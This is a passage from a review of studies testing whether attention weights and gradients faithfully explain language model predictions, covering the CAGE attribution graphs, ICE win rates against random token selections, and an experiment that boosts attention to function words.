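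Huang and Chan also counted decision flips, which remain usable when a model is prompted for a single label. They deleted 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and averaged the share of flipped decisions over the deletions, so higher is better. For this test they also ran Grad-ELLM with the original softmax weights, the version closest to scaled attention. It scored 0.284 on Llama, compared with 0.276 for last-layer attention, but 0.270 on Mistral, compared with 0.302. When they restored tokens instead of deleting them, attention did better on both models. Scaled attention's clear advantage over attention in 2019 does not reappear here, but the conditions differ because Huang and Chan removed words instead of attention weights, combined several layers and discarded negative products.

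### Passing credit back through generated sentences

When a model solves a problem in steps, much of the evidence for its final answer is in the sentences it has just written. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, observe that the usual practice, which they call row attribution, ignores this evidence. It scores how much each generated token depends on all the earlier text, but keeps only the scores for the prompt and adds them up. Their method, CAGE, also keeps the scores for generated text and uses them to trace influence through that text back to the prompt.

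CAGE can start from any attribution method, which supplies a score for the influence of each sentence on every later generated sentence. It sets negative scores to zero and divides the scores for each generated sentence by their sum. The results form a matrix A, in which the influences on each generated sentence add up to 1. The total influence is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

The first term measures direct influence, the second measures influence that passes through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The series is finite because a sentence can depend only on earlier ones.

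Suppose a prompt reads "Tom has 3 bags of 4 apples. He eats 5." The model writes "The bags hold 12 apples", with 0.9 of the influence coming from the first sentence of the prompt and 0.1 from the second. It then writes "So 7 are left", with 0.7 of the influence coming from the sentence it just wrote and 0.3 from "He eats 5". Row attribution gives "He eats 5" all the credit for the answer. CAGE gives the sentence about the bags 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 and "He eats 5" 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37.

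The calculation is similar to attention rollout, with generated sentences in place of layers, and has similar weaknesses. It loses evidence against an output. Because the influences on each sentence must add up to 1, a sentence the model generated mostly from memory also passes on as much credit as one it copied from the prompt.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five attribution methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test, they inserted irrelevant sentences into arithmetic problems and counted how many relevant sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. CAGE improved this count in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40 per cent on average. But the test assumes that a model uses every relevant sentence about equally, so it partly measures whether an explanation looks right.

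The other test removed prompt sentences in ranked order and measured the probability of the original output. CAGE did better than row attribution in all 120 comparisons, though a few differences were as small as 0.001. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 8B. A smaller area under the curve is better. MorehopQA contains questions that require several steps of reasoning.

| Source of the scores | MorehopQA, row | MorehopQA, CAGE | Arithmetic, row | Arithmetic, CAGE |
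|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 | 0.429 | 0.409 |
| Removing each sentence | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.285 | 0.221 |

Multiplying the integrated gradients by attention made almost no difference. This does not test scaled attention, because the integrated gradients are computed for the token embeddings rather than the attention weights. Removing sentences one at a time scored much better, but the comparison favours this method because it replaces the removed sentences with the same end-of-text tokens that the test uses.

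Filling A takes most of the computation, because the underlying method has to score every generated sentence against all the text before it. Once A is filled, CAGE can explain any part of the output with little further calculation.

### Attention and gradients compared with random choices

A large drop in probability may show only that the model needs most of its input. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, therefore judge an explanation by how often it beats random selections of the same size. They keep the 20 per cent of tokens with the highest scores, remove or replace the others, and compute how much of the original prediction survives:

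(s(rationale) − s(empty)) / (s(full text) − s(empty))

where s is the model's score for its original prediction. They repeat this for 50 random sets of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50 per cent.

Comparing a selection with random ones can reverse the verdict based on its raw score. Basu and Chakraborty also applied this comparison to the reasoning steps of ten large models. In one case, removing the selected steps gave a high raw comprehensiveness of 0.95, but the selection beat only 19 per cent of random ones. The raw score and the win rate (the share of random selections beaten) led to different verdicts in 44 per cent of 120 such comparisons.

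Basu and Chakraborty's main experiment covered attention and gradients in seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They averaged attention over all layers and heads. The models were prompted to classify texts, so the results apply to choosing one label, not to generating long passages. The researchers either deleted the unselected tokens or replaced them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, filtering out words that reveal the label. The table shows win rates in per cent, averaged here over the seven models.

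| Task | Attention, deletion | Attention, replacement | Gradient, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews (SST) | 57 | 53 | 47 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 69 | 74 | 65 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 73 | 66 | 59 |
| News topics (AG News) | 56 | 54 | 49 |

When tokens were deleted, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and method fell below 50 per cent, 14 of them for gradients and 4 for attention. Some gradient failures were obvious. For example, in a review containing "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive", the word ranked first by gradients for one Llama model was "a". Replacing tokens instead of deleting them raised the number of attention results below 50 per cent from 4 to 7 out of 28.

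Results varied widely around these averages. On e-SNLI, attention in Llama 3.2 had a win rate of 86.4 per cent with deletion and 42.6 per cent with replacement, while the gradient stayed at about 83 per cent under both. Attention in Qwen scored about 77 per cent with either method, which is much better evidence that the attention ranking is informative. Rewording the prompt also made a large difference. For GPT-2 on SST, the win rate of attention was 72.7 per cent with one prompt and 43.4 per cent with another. However, GPT-2's accuracy on these prompts was only 52 and 59 per cent, and when guesses are nearly random, there are unlikely to be decisive words for an explanation to identify.

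Both kinds of removal still produce unnatural text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, address this by training a model with a mask token that stands for missing text, so that inputs with words removed resemble its training data.

On e-SNLI, Basu and Chakraborty also measured the correlation between win rates and the overlap of the selected words with words that people had marked as reasons. Every correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value in the three models they examined. With 351 to 493 texts per correlation, the samples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14 but could have missed a weaker one. The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness.

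### Which gradient each study used

That attention beat gradients in ICE may seem to contradict Serrano and Smith, who found the opposite. But the studies used different gradients.

| Study | Use of attention | Gradient of the output with respect to |
|---|---|---|
| Serrano and Smith | Weights of the last attention layer | Those weights |
| Huang and Chan | Rescaled weights from several layers | The attention output, which yields the gradient of the weights |
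| Cohen-Wang and colleagues | Average or learned combination of heads | Token embeddings, in absolute value |
| Walker and Ewetz | Total over heads and layers, multiplied by integrated gradients | Token embeddings, averaged along a path |
| Kang and colleagues | Average or learned combination of heads | Image pixels |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Average over heads and layers | Not specified, but the scores are for input tokens |

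If ICE used input gradients, as is usual for scores of this kind, its result agrees with what Chrysostomou and Aletras found for BERT in 2021, when attention did better than both gradient × input and integrated gradients on most datasets. Kang and colleagues found the reverse for images, where input gradients did far better than average attention. Whether attention or input gradients do better therefore depends on the model and the task, and neither result is much evidence about scaled attention. Of the studies in the table that examined language models, only Huang and Chan's used a method similar to scaled attention, with mixed results.

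### Shifting attention directly

In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya published *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, which returns to Jain and Wallace's approach of changing attention and observing the output. They studied punctuation and function words (articles and prepositions), which some researchers think help a model carry context forward. They added a constant to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With the largest constant, attention to these tokens at a distance of five tokens rose by 16 to 24 per cent.

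The models' behaviour mostly did not improve. GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters showed no significant improvement. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did worse, by up to 5 percentage points, but that result comes from two runs. OPT-1.3B improved slightly at short distances and got slightly worse at long ones. Dangal and Shakya report these effects as changes in "degradation", which they use to mean both the fall in attention with distance and worse predictions, so it is unclear how directly the figures measure behaviour.

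They conclude that function words matter because of what their vectors contain, not how much attention they receive. This is possible because extra weight on a vector matters only if its evidence differs from the average. The result is compatible with Jain and Wallace's, but the experiment doesn't test whether attention ranks words correctly, because it favoured a whole category of words regardless of their role in any prediction. It was also less targeted than Jain and Wallace's experiment, which changed one layer's weights and kept the vectors fixed. Changing the weights in every layer also alters the vectors in all later layers.

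In a second experiment, Dangal and Shakya gave each model four invented facts separated by unrelated text, then tested whether it could recall the name in one of them. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT ranked the right name above the other three in 84 per cent of trials and the smaller Llama model in 58.5 per cent. In their measurements, attention fell more steeply with distance in Llama, so its worse recall is what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya write that the result is the opposite. Comparing distances within each model supports them better. In OPT, recall rose from 36 to 84 per cent as the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, while average attention fell. However, greater distances also put more text between the facts, which may have made the names easier to tell apart.
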